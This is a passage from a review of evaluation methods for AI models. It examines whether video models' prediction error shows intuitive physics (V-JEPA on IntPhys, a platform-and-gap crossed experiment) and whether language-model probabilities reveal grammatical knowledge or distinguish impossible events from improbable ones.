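Bordes and colleagues suggest that short memory is one reason for the drop. If a model has lost all information about a hidden object, we can't tell from its prediction error whether it would have predicted the object's return had it kept that information. Low scores on IntPhys 2 are therefore weak evidence that V-JEPA lacks object permanence, but they show that its 98% score on IntPhys doesn't carry over to more realistic scenes.

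Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether video of what children see would be better training data. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52% in their tests. Garrido's model, trained on 128 hours of video, scored 54%, though it had scored above 70% on every property in the original IntPhys.

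Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos, one that the models got right and one that they got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. A slight difference in the averages decided the answer, so the answer is very sensitive to noise. The study can't settle whether children learn physics from what they see, because 472 hours is only a small part of a child's visual experience and leaves out everything the child learns by handling things. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

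### A sphere over a platform or a gap

A benchmark score doesn't show which feature of a video raised the error. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) uses a crossed design to test which features raise it in V-JEPA 2.

A computer-generated sphere drops towards a small platform. The platform is solid in half of the videos. In the other half, it has a gap in the middle, and a second platform further down catches the sphere. The model receives the first second of a four-second video, and this clip ends just before the sphere reaches the upper platform. The sphere then either stops at that height or keeps falling. The researchers made 256 versions of the scene, varying the sphere's size and starting position, the camera and the colours.

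| | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Gap | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

Stopping produced the higher average error in both rows, although it is impossible only over the gap. Subtracting the possible outcome's error from the impossible outcome's therefore gives +0.0069 over the gap and −0.0067 on the solid platform.

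The algebra that Bogartz and colleagues applied to the rotating screen also works here. Let T be the extra error when the sphere stops, and V the extra error when the event is impossible. Then:

gap: V + T = 0.0069

solid platform: V − T = −0.0067

Solving these gives T = 0.0068 and V = 0.0001. The margin of error on each of the two measured differences is about 0.0007, so V is too small to distinguish from zero. When Hristov and colleagues tinted the whole video, the same calculation gave V = −0.0002. Almost all of the difference in error comes from how the sphere moves.

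Within each row, the two videos are identical until the model has to make its prediction, so it makes the same prediction for both. That prediction was closer to the fall, even when a solid platform was in the way. The model may extend the downward motion and ignore the platform. Or the features of a sphere resting at the upper level may be harder to predict for some other reason, such as how much of it the camera can see. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one, the error doesn't reflect whether the event is possible.

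Hristov and colleagues also tried using the score to detect impossible videos. They chose the best threshold on 24 separate versions of the scene, then flagged every test video whose error reached it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible videos not flagged and the share of impossible videos flagged.

| | Possible videos flagged | Impossible videos missed | Balanced accuracy |
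|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 46% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 38% | 1% | 80.7% |
| Both | 69% | 23% | 53.9% |

The alarm flagged every video in which the sphere landed normally on a solid platform. An experimenter who tested only the gap would have found about 81% accuracy and might have reported that the model knows unsupported objects fall. The overall figure of 53.9% is just as misleading, because it looks like weak understanding but is the average of one good result and one far worse than guessing.

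This test uses one kind of scene and one model. The solid and split platforms also differ in their shadows and in how much of the sphere they hide. These differences cancel out if they affect the prediction error equally when the sphere stops and when it falls. But they would not cancel if, for example, the solid platform briefly hid a sphere passing through it and this made the sphere's features easier to predict. That could lower the error for an impossible event and mask a real response to the violation.

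### What a classifier can find and what the error tracks

Hristov and colleagues also asked whether V-JEPA 2's features contain any information about physical possibility. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to label IntPhys 2 videos as possible or impossible from those features. On scenes it had not seen, the probe was right 57.9% of the time. A probe trained on VideoMAE2's features scored 49.2%, and one trained on basic pixel statistics scored 50.0%, so the V-JEPA 2 result probably doesn't come from overall colour or brightness. Researchers who use probes to find out whether a model recognises a test also worry about this kind of shortcut.

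The evidence is modest, though. The 57.9% score includes results on copies of the videos with altered colours or brightness. On the originals alone, the probe scored 54.8%, which was not clearly better than the 51.8% from pixel statistics. The researchers also revised how they split the scenes after seeing earlier results.

Even a much more accurate probe would not show that prediction error measures physical surprise. A probe learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature, so it can pick out a small but consistent difference between possible and impossible events. The error score adds up the mismatches in all the features without using labels to weight them, so a large mismatch caused by motion can hide a small one caused by a violation of physics.

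By the same reasoning, the platform experiment doesn't prove that V-JEPA 2 has no information about whether a platform can hold a sphere. The researchers didn't train a probe to tell possible from impossible events in those videos. That would be a demanding test, because neither the platform nor the sphere's motion alone reveals the answer, so the probe could succeed only if the features combined the two.

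A frozen-frame control gives another reason to distrust the raw score. Hristov and colleagues took 192 videos of collisions, falling dominoes and objects pushed into water from the Physion++ benchmark. They divided each video into short windows and made still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. Although nothing happens in a still, the stills had a higher error on average than the real windows. In a typical video, about 84% of the real windows had an error no higher than the average of their stills.

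A perfectly still video may just be unusual for a model trained on real footage. A frozen video of a falling domino is also physically impossible, because the domino hangs in mid-topple, and a defender could argue that this raises the error. But in a smaller pilot, freezing the first frame also raised the error in six high-error segments where almost nothing moved.

Tinting or darkening a whole window, which breaks no physical law, slightly *lowered* the average error. But in all of these Physion++ tests, the encoder processed the full window, including the frames it was supposed to predict. The platform experiment didn't have this flaw, so the two sets of results may not reflect the same process.

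### Scoring only where and when the violation is visible

V-JEPA's surprise score averages over every patch of every predicted frame, most of which have nothing to do with the violation. Xu and Cai instead measured error only where the violation could be seen. They counted only the patches where the relevant object's outlines in the possible and impossible videos didn't match, starting from the first frame in which the object differed between the two.

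They compared this local score with a whole-video score on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, using a V-JEPA model they had trained on recordings from cameras worn by infants and young children.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-video score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Whole-video score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In one pair, the error where the violation happened was higher for the impossible event, but error in the rest of the picture outweighed this difference. In another, the whole-video score was correct only because of error elsewhere in the scene.

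However, the 28.7% comes from early in training, when both scores were below chance. According to the table, the whole-video score was right on 44% of pairs and the local score on 47%. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, as they had before any training, but accuracy was still close to 50%. Two scores can therefore agree on most pairs without either one detecting violations.

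Results from better models are more informative. On the Physical Concepts tests of continuity, the V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues had trained on children's recordings got about 80% with whole-video scoring and 54% with local scoring, so most of its apparent success came from something other than the visible violation. The original large V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%, so local scoring does not remove all of V-JEPA's success.

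Local scoring has a confound of its own. If an object vanishes, the patches where it should have been show plain background in the impossible video and a moving object in the possible one. Background is usually easier to predict, so the local score can be negative even if the model predicted that the object would be there. Xu and Cai show an IntPhys pair for which three of their four models had more error at the site of the violation in the possible video, and they suggest that motion in that video is the reason. In the platform experiment, measuring error only around the sphere would still compare a stopped sphere with a falling one. Finding out what caused the error at a given location therefore still takes a crossed design.

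### Teleporting an object or changing its colour

Another way to separate physics from appearance is to compare a video in which an object jumps to a new place with one in which it changes colour. If the model's prediction error reflects physical expectations, the jump should raise it more than the colour change does. If the error reflects visual change in general, both should raise it.

Hristov and colleagues tried this with V-JEPA 2 in eight computer-generated scenes. The versions of each scene were identical for the first second, then one object either jumped upwards and stayed displaced or changed colour. A jump of a quarter of the object's width raised the error about as much as a large colour change, and a jump of half its width raised it about as much as an even larger colour change. The differences were 0.0003 and 0.0002, with margins of error several times as large. Eight scenes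 are too few to show that the effects are equal, and a longer jump might well have produced a clear difference. It is not obvious how far an object has to jump to match a given change of colour.

Making the two changes equally large in pixels doesn't solve this. In a simulated task called PushT, a blue disc pushes a grey block towards a target. Hristov and colleagues recoloured the block either blue, like the disc, or orange, changing the pixels by nearly the same amount in each case. They tested LeWorldModel, a small model that predicts the next frame's features from the current scene and an action. Its prediction error was higher for the blue block than for the orange one in 233 of 256 trials.

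Comparing raw scores can even reverse the result. In another PushT experiment, the researchers either recoloured a still scene or told the model that the disc had moved in the opposite direction from the one it had really taken. These are the average errors for DINO-WM, another model that takes actions as input:

| | Before the change | After the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still scene, new colour | 0.062 | 0.112 | 0.050 |
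| Moving scene, reversed action | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.003 |

The colour change raised the prediction error about 16 times as much as the wrong action did. But the moving scene was hard to predict even with the correct action, so a researcher who looked only at the scores after each change would conclude that the model is twice as sensitive to a wrong action as to a new colour. A fair comparison of teleporting with recolouring therefore needs a baseline for each.

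*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model's surprise reliably detects physically implausible events. Hristov and colleagues confirmed that the model's error also rises when it is given the wrong action, so the model does use the action. But *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model of this type, trained in the usual way, predicted the difference between two actions' outcomes no better than a constant guess. A rise in error after a wrong action therefore doesn't show that a model has learned what the right action does.

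A sudden change of colour is also a violation, since objects don't normally change colour by themselves. GRASP and IntPhys 2 both include such changes among their impossible events. A model that responded equally to a jump and a colour change might have learned that objects keep both their place and their colour. Showing the object in the new colour from the first frame avoids this problem, because then nothing impossible happens. The jump also needs a control, such as a video in which the object moves to the same place in an ordinary way.

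### The best defence of V-JEPA

A preference for one kind of motion cannot explain V-JEPA's results on IntPhys. Each outcome in IntPhys is possible in one scene and impossible in another, so a model with only such a preference would score 50%, whereas V-JEPA scored 98%. The platform experiment tests whether solid objects block each other, and Garrido and colleagues had already found that training did not improve V-JEPA's performance on solidity or collisions. They suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos. V-JEPA could have learned that objects persist and keep their shape without learning that they block each other.

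Objects vanish, appear or change shape in the impossible IntPhys videos but not in the possible ones, and grouping the videos in fours doesn't remove this difference. V-JEPA could therefore tell them apart by detecting sudden changes alone when the change is visible. In some videos, though, the change happens behind a screen, where comparing one frame with the next would not reveal it. The largest V-JEPA made errors on fewer than 1% of those pairs, so it must retain some information about the object while it is hidden. This is close to what psychologists mean by object permanence, though only over a second or two.

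The defence is weaker for support, where V-JEPA scored 98% on GRASP. If a GRASP pair compares an unsupported object that falls with one that stays in the air, a model that always predicts falling would get the pair right, just as V-JEPA 2 did over the gap. Testing whether this explains the score would require adding scenes with solid support.

Defenders could also say that the fixed threshold was unfair, because V-JEPA's developers compare matched pairs and never claimed that one cut-off would work for every scene. That is a reasonable answer to the false alarms, but not to the reversal between the platform and the gap, which appeared in matched pairs. Researchers also use scores like this to choose the most physically plausible of several generated videos, which don't come in pairs that differ only in a violation.

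In simple scenes, V-JEPA's error is higher when an object disappears or changes shape, and neither untrained networks nor a preference for one outcome accounts for this. This finding is narrower than the claim Garrido and colleagues make, and it doesn't support a general understanding of physics. A stricter test of object permanence would independently vary whether an object disappears and whether something in the scene would explain its disappearance. For example, a ball could roll behind a screen and not come out. Half of the videos would have a hole in the floor behind the screen, visible just before the ball arrives. If the error were high only when there was no hole, it would be much harder to explain the error as a response to the missing ball alone.

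## Sentence probability as a test of grammatical knowledge

Whether a sentence is grammatical is a different question from how likely anyone is to say it. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical, although hardly anyone had a reason to say it. The same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Researchers who want to know whether a language model has learned grammar must infer this from the probabilities it assigns to sentences, which depend on much besides grammar.

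### The minimal-pair test

The usual test compares two nearly identical sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Linzen and others used such pairs in 2016, and *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) became the standard benchmark for this test. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, each testing one contrast. When people chose the better sentence, their majority verdict matched the labels 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched them 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a model that only counted sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%.

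The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have about the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Without these controls, an ungrammatical sentence can easily be more probable than a grammatical one.

Length alone can make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a grammatical sentence twice as long, about a key too rusted to fit into its keyhole. They report that GPT-2 gives one of them 146 trillion times the probability of the other. They write that the longer sentence is the more probable one, but their argument only makes sense if the shorter one is. A factor of 146 trillion is about 47 bits, roughly the difference nine extra words would make at 5 bits each.

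Word frequency can also make an ungrammatical sentence more probable than a grammatical one. Suppose an agreement error lowers a sentence's log probability by 5 bits, and using "felines" instead of "cats" lowers it by 8 because "felines" is 256 times rarer. The log probability of "The cats annoys Tim" is then 3 bits higher than that of "The felines annoy Tim". Subject matter can have the same effect. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

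Even a closely matched pair can contain a frequency confound. If "annoy" is more common than "annoys", a model that doesn't use the subject will still assign "The cats annoy Tim" a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim". Adding the pair "The cat annoys Tim" and "The cat annoy Tim" exposes this, because the same model will assign the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests a related problem, whether a model's preferences persist when the words are rare, by rebuilding BLiMP-style pairs with words from set frequency ranges.

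### Separating the message from its form

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal argument for using matched pairs. They treat a sentence as the result of someone choosing a message m and then expressing it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s adds up every way it could have arisen:

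P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. Choosing "Sam gave the children presents" over "Sam gave presents to the children" therefore counts as choosing a different message. A rare word or a longer sentence lowers P(m) in the same way.

Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors a speaker could make. If errors are rare, nearly all of a grammatical sentence's probability comes from people who meant it, and the sum reduces to:

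grammatical sentence: log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

same message with one error: log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

If speakers make an error in 1 sentence out of 100 and there are 10 errors to choose from, ε/K is 1/1,000, a penalty of about 10 bits. Suppose people write about one moon 4,000 times as often as about several, a difference of about 12 bits. Then "The moon emerge" is about 10 bits less probable than "The moon emerges", and "The moons emerge" is about 12 bits less probable, so the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

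Two sentences can look almost identical without sharing a message. Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", which differ by one letter, among the minimal pairs in this example. But their definition requires the ungrammatical string to be a likely attempt at the same message, and someone who writes "The moon emerge" probably means one moon. Similarly, "The cats annoys Tim" could be a mistaken attempt at "The cat annoys Tim".

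### Testing the three predictions

Both approximations contain log P(m), so the two log-probabilities should be correlated across pairs, and less strongly when the messages differ more. Hu and colleagues tested this on about 202,000 English pairs with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, and on about 75,000 Chinese pairs with two models trained on Chinese. The correlation was strong and positive in both languages, and it generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning, as measured by a separate model that represents meanings as lists of numbers. But this is little evidence of grammatical knowledge, because the sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, and a model based only on word frequencies would produce the same correlation.

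Subtracting one approximation from the other removes the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log(ε/K)

Hu and colleagues assume that people's ratings of a sentence also combine the plausibility of its message with the errors in its form. Linguists call these acceptability ratings, and *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) explains that they reflect meaning, context and length as well as grammar. If the messages of the two sentences in a pair are equally plausible, the difference in ratings should track the difference in log-probability. The researchers started with 1,883 English pairs and 213 Chinese pairs in which people had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale, then dropped roughly the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. The two differences were correlated in both languages. The correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English,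 as predicted, but not clearly so in Chinese.

This is better evidence than the correlation within pairs, because it connects the models' numbers to human judgments. But the derivation assumes that every error lowers probability by nearly the same amount. If every pair contained one error and all errors had the same effect, there would be no variation to correlate. The framework doesn't explain why some single errors should bother people and lower probabilities more than others.

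The remaining prediction concerns unpaired sentences. A grammatical sentence g is more probable than an unrelated ungrammatical sentence u only if

log P(m_g) − log P(m_u) > log(ε/K)

With the 10-bit penalty above, u is the more probable sentence whenever its message is more than 1,000 times as probable as the other sentence's, and the probabilities of unrelated messages often differ by far more than that. The probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should therefore overlap.

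Hu and colleagues measured the overlap by the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, where 50% means no separation. It never exceeded 75% for any of five scores. One of these, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), corrects for both length and word frequency in a sentence of N words:

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [log p(word | preceding text) − log p(word)]

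SLOR and the average log-probability per word did best, so correcting for length helped. On matched pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. This figure and the best score without matching are both percentages of correct comparisons, so matching may have added as little as five points. The overlap also can't show whether models know grammar, since a critic who thinks they know none would predict it too.

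### Cold water, cold tears and cold laptops

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier tests varied only grammar, so they couldn't show whether a low probability reflected ungrammaticality or some other kind of oddness. The paper therefore compares ungrammatical sentences with sentences that are grammatical but odd.

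Their benchmark has 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", each with four altered endings. They first tested four models and later expanded to eight, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They reasoned that if surprisal is a sign of grammaticality, reversing the adjective and noun should raise surprisal the most. The table gives the range of estimates across the eight models, in bits according to the paper's formula.

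| Ending | What is wrong | Extra surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | nothing, but the phrase is less common | 0.0 to 1.0 over "cold water" |
| water cold | word order | at least 7.9 over the "beer" condition |
| cold tears | an odd thing to crave | −0.2 to 2.3 over "water cold" |
| cold laptops | laptops are not drinkable | 2.3 to 4.7 over "water cold" |

All eight models gave the "laptops" kind of sentence significantly higher surprisal than the ungrammatical kind. The "tears" kind had significantly higher surprisal than the ungrammatical kind in only one model, and the difference was not significant in the other seven. Leivada and colleagues conclude that surprisal is not a reliable sign of grammatical knowledge, because the size of a surprisal value does not show whether a sentence contains a grammatical error.

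They also checked the usual confounds. The final noun's frequency made no significant difference in any model, while its length in syllables did in four of them. But the benchmark is too small to rule out modest frequency effects. For Gemma-2b, the difference between the common and less common phrases could have been anywhere from −1.3 to 1.3 bits, and doubling a word's frequency would account for only 1 bit.

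The choice of error is a more serious weakness. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one error, putting the noun before the adjective, and that this order is normal in Spanish, which multilingual models have also learned. English also allows it in some phrases, such as "a glass of water cold enough to drink". A worse error might have produced higher surprisal.

### What the comparison must hold fixed

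Hu and colleagues' equation predicts these results. "Water cold" probably expresses the same message as "cold water", so the extra 7.9 bits or more reflect its form. "Cold laptops" is grammatical, but its message is very improbable. An improbable enough message can lower a string's probability more than a grammatical error does, and neither side disputes that probability depends on both message and form.

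Their dispute is mainly about what a fair test must hold fixed. Leivada and colleagues ask whether surprisal alone can show that a sentence is ungrammatical, and it can't. Hu and colleagues ask whether the difference in surprisal between two sentences with the same message shows the effect of grammar. That difference can isolate grammar's effect even if many other things raise surprisal, just as weighing a suitcase before and after removing a coat gives the coat's weight.

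Crossing message with form would test this directly:

| | Normal order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible message | cold water | water cold |
| Implausible message | cold laptops | laptops cold |

Leivada and colleagues tested every cell except "laptops cold". If form has its own effect, reversing the order should raise surprisal by a similar amount in both rows. Hu and colleagues' English data include 67,000 pairs with implausible messages, which allow a similar comparison with other errors.

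Leivada and two co-authors argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing the other sentence in its pair, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people in an important way. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit the system being tested, as nobody would measure a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. This is a fair defence of using pairs to detect knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model's knowledge is like ours.

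The factual disagreement is over what causes the penalty for bad form. Hu and colleagues think the penalty can reveal what a model has learned about grammatical structure, while Leivada and colleagues think it may show only that the string poorly matches the forms in the training data. Both explanations predict higher surprisal for "water cold", so neither the 7.9 bits nor the 80% accuracy can distinguish between them.

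### Asking the model directly

Researchers could instead ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in six models, the newest of which were versions of GPT-3.5. For the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", they compared the probabilities of the two sentences directly. They also asked the models whether each was a good sentence of English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

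Measuring probability nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the task and its prompt became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Part of the gap came from having models judge sentences one at a time. When the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was better, accuracy rose in every model that had been above chance.

A bias towards "Yes" can explain some of this. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the good sentence and 0.7 for the bad one, it distinguishes them but still answers "Yes" to both. Answering also requires the model to interpret the question and report its judgment. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English perfectly and still fail. Conversely, a model might answer correctly by repeating a textbook rule that its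 own word predictions don't follow.

Asking a model whether sentences are grammatical and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them are not equivalent methods, even when both are accurate. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) reports that both were highly accurate across 21 open models. But a model's answers predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than the answers of another model with nearly the same knowledge would be expected to, so they gave no evidence of special access to those probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this is a null result. If the result is right, larger models may judge sentences using separate knowledge from what they use to produce them.

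### From grammatical pairs to a concept of grammaticality

Success on one kind of sentence pair doesn't show that a model has learned the rule behind it. In BLiMP, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical and "Brett knew that many waiters find" is not, because "find" lacks an object. If "find" has an object, "that" is correct and "what" is wrong. Warstadt and colleagues found that models mostly succeeded when "that" was correct and failed when "what" was, a pattern that a simple preference for "that" would produce. Template-generated sentences also tend to have little structural variety, a problem raised in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), so a high score may not carry over to more varied English. Warstadt and colleagues suggest testing models on invented words, which they can't have memorised.

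A concept of grammaticality would also have to cover different kinds of error. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for such a concept in the activations of 25 models. They subtracted the average activations for ungrammatical sentences from those for grammatical ones, and used the difference to classify new sentences. This worked across many kinds of error, and other properties of the sentences, such as plausibility, did not fully explain its success. As a control, they applied the method to the word just before an error, where the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence are both still grammatical, and it did about as well as a classifier with shuffled labels.

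Wang and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. It separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, but was worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. In Dutch, their probe for the model Gemma-2-9B ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one 73% of the time, compared with 63% for probability. On matched Dutch pairs, probability was slightly better, at 86% to 84%. The probe therefore helped most when the sentences being compared had different messages, although in Chinese it also did better than probability on matched pairs.

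These results count against the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood is "entirely foreign" to language models. But they don't show that a model uses the distinction, because the researchers' classifier did the sorting.

Someone can also follow grammatical rules without having a concept of grammaticality. A four-year-old may reliably say "the cats are" without being able to think of a sentence as ungrammatical. A person with the concept can use it to infer that a writer is still learning English, or that a strange sentence needs a different word order rather than a different topic. Questions can test whether a model makes such inferences, which sentence probabilities alone can't do. Direct questions are a poor test of whether a model knows grammar because the model must also understand the word "grammatical", but a test of the concept should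 measure that understanding too.

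## Telling impossible events from improbable ones

"The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" is grammatical but describes an impossible event. If an explorer gives the ticket instead, the event is very unlikely but possible. We might expect a language model that understood the difference to assign higher surprisal to the brake sentence.

Impossible sentences usually have higher surprisal than ordinary ones, but this is weak evidence that a model can tell impossible events from improbable ones, because impossible sentences tend to differ from ordinary ones in two other ways. They describe unusual events, which people seldom write about, and they often contain a word that has little to do with the rest of the sentence. In "The car was given a parking ticket by the stamp", for example, a model that had learned only which words occur near "parking ticket" would give "stamp" a high surprisal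 without any information about what stamps can do.

Counting events in text can't separate the impossible from the improbable either. As *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out, a recorded event must be plausible, but many plausible events have never been recorded. For example, texts about parking tickets may never mention explorers or brakes. Fiction and metaphor also describe many impossible events.

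### Explorers, brakes and stamps

Most earlier studies compared impossible events with typical ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, also compared them with events that are possible but odd. Their English sentences come from an experiment on human language comprehension by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, and each set has five possible endings. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

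| Last word | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

A model passes a pair if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The paper reports 35 models, but its results list 40, from ten families that include Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The largest has 14 billion parameters. All are base models, trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions. The averages below weight all 40 models equally, and the words from the example stand for each type of pair.

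| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% | 95–100% |
| doctor | medication | 93% | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 95% | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 75% | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 78% | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 32% | 17–43% |

In the last comparison, where the impossible word fits the subject and the possible word does not, every model scored below chance. Gemma 2 9B scored lowest and BLOOM 1.7B highest. An experimenter who ran only the first comparison would instead conclude that models can tell possible events from impossible ones almost perfectly. In a Mandarin version with 25 models, scores on the last comparison ranged from 22% to 50%.

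Models got worse at this comparison with training. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The largest model's score fell from 46% with random weights to 29% at the end of training, while its score on pairs of the doctor and medication type rose from 43% to 92%.

### What remains when relatedness is equal

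Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". But the last four rows of the table, which form a crossed design, support a less drastic conclusion. In two of those rows, the possible and impossible words are either both related to the context or both unrelated, so relatedness is little help in telling them apart. The models still favoured the possible sentence about 76% of the time in those rows.

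The odds rise to about 21 to 1 when only the possible word is related, and fall to about 0.48 to 1 when only the impossible word is. These figures are almost exactly 3.2 multiplied and divided by 6.6. This suggests that something associated with possibility favours the right answer even in the hardest pairs, but that relatedness outweighs it, just as an unlikely message can outweigh a grammatical error. A score of 32% therefore doesn't show that possibility has no effect on a model's probabilities.

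The "something" may not be possibility, though. "Patient" and "medication" both count as untypical endings, but people rated the impossible sentences less plausible than the possible ones, so the two types are not equally untypical. All the impossible English sentences also put a thing where the verb needs a person or animal, so a model that just predicted a person after "was discovered by the" would usually be right.

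The Mandarin sentences change the verb and keep the nouns the same, which makes this shortcut harder to use. In one pair, a student either "hung" a maths problem, which is possible, or "restrained" it, which is not, and neither verb is related to the context. On pairs like this, the 25 models averaged 55%. With fewer than 60 pairs, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. The Mandarin materials differ from the English ones in other ways, so the lower score doesn't prove that the English models were relying on a preference for people, but it does make the 78% for "guest" and "stamp" weaker evidence of understanding.

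Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take the verb into account. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. Four open models were correct for both verbs in 45% to 50% of pairs. Random answers would be correct for both in 25% of pairs, and a model that always expected a person would never be. The models therefore use the verb, but not reliably.

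Word frequency is another confound in the English sentences. Models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Relatedness and typicality still affected accuracy after Michaelov and colleagues accounted for frequency. But every pair contained one possible and one impossible sentence, so their analysis does not separately estimate the effect of possibility.

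### Subtracting one kind of sentence from another

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the distinction between impossible and improbable events in models' activations instead of their output probabilities. They used sentences from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which come in four main kinds. Chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable, because it would make no sense in any world.

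Lepori and colleagues built their difference vectors much as Li and Kim built their grammaticality classifiers. They paired probable sentences with impossible ones and recorded a model's activations at the full stop of each sentence. They then subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the probable sentence's in each pair and averaged the differences over all the pairs.

To classify a new pair of sentences, they multiplied each sentence's activations by the matching numbers in the vector and added up the results. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one. For example, if the vector is (2, −1), a sentence with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5 and one with activations (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 = 0, so the first counts as probable. They made a separate vector for each pair of categories and used part of the data to choose which layer of the model to take activations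 from.

They then tested the vectors on sentences from three other studies. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every available pair of categories. The vectors also beat random vectors and principal components, which are the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Results were mixed in the six smaller models, where sentence probability was better than the vectors at telling probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

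The test sentences included Vega-Mendoza's hard pairs, such as scientific research funded by a traveller or by a microscope. The vectors separated these reliably, although sentence probability was usually wrong. But principal components also did well, which suggests that a broad feature of the sentences, such as whether the last word names a person, might be enough to separate them.

A different set of pairs counts against that explanation. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so neither word frequency nor general topic separates them. In this pair, the *nonsensical* sentence ends with a person. A vector that only registered a person at the end would get the traveller pair right and the teacher pair wrong. Only the difference vectors handled both sets. However, the first set contrasts improbable with inconceivable sentences and the second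 contrasts probable with inconceivable ones, so this is not quite a crossed test of a single vector.

The two papers also label these sentences differently. Michaelov and colleagues call a microscope that funds research "impossible", while Lepori and colleagues call it "inconceivable" and reserve "impossible" for events that break a law of nature. Handling the microscope sentence correctly therefore doesn't show that a model can tell physically impossible events from improbable ones. Of the distinctions Lepori and colleagues tracked, that one emerged last during training, and it also required larger models and later layers.

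### Predicting how people sort the same sentences

The 149 participants in Hu, Sosa and Ullman's task sorted the four kinds of sentence and readily separated impossible events from inconceivable ones, which the instructions called "nonsense". But when people rated likelihood from 0 to 100, both kinds scored near zero, with no detectable difference. A simple cut-off on perceived likelihood therefore can't explain how people tell them apart. Language models' sentence probabilities did separate the two kinds.

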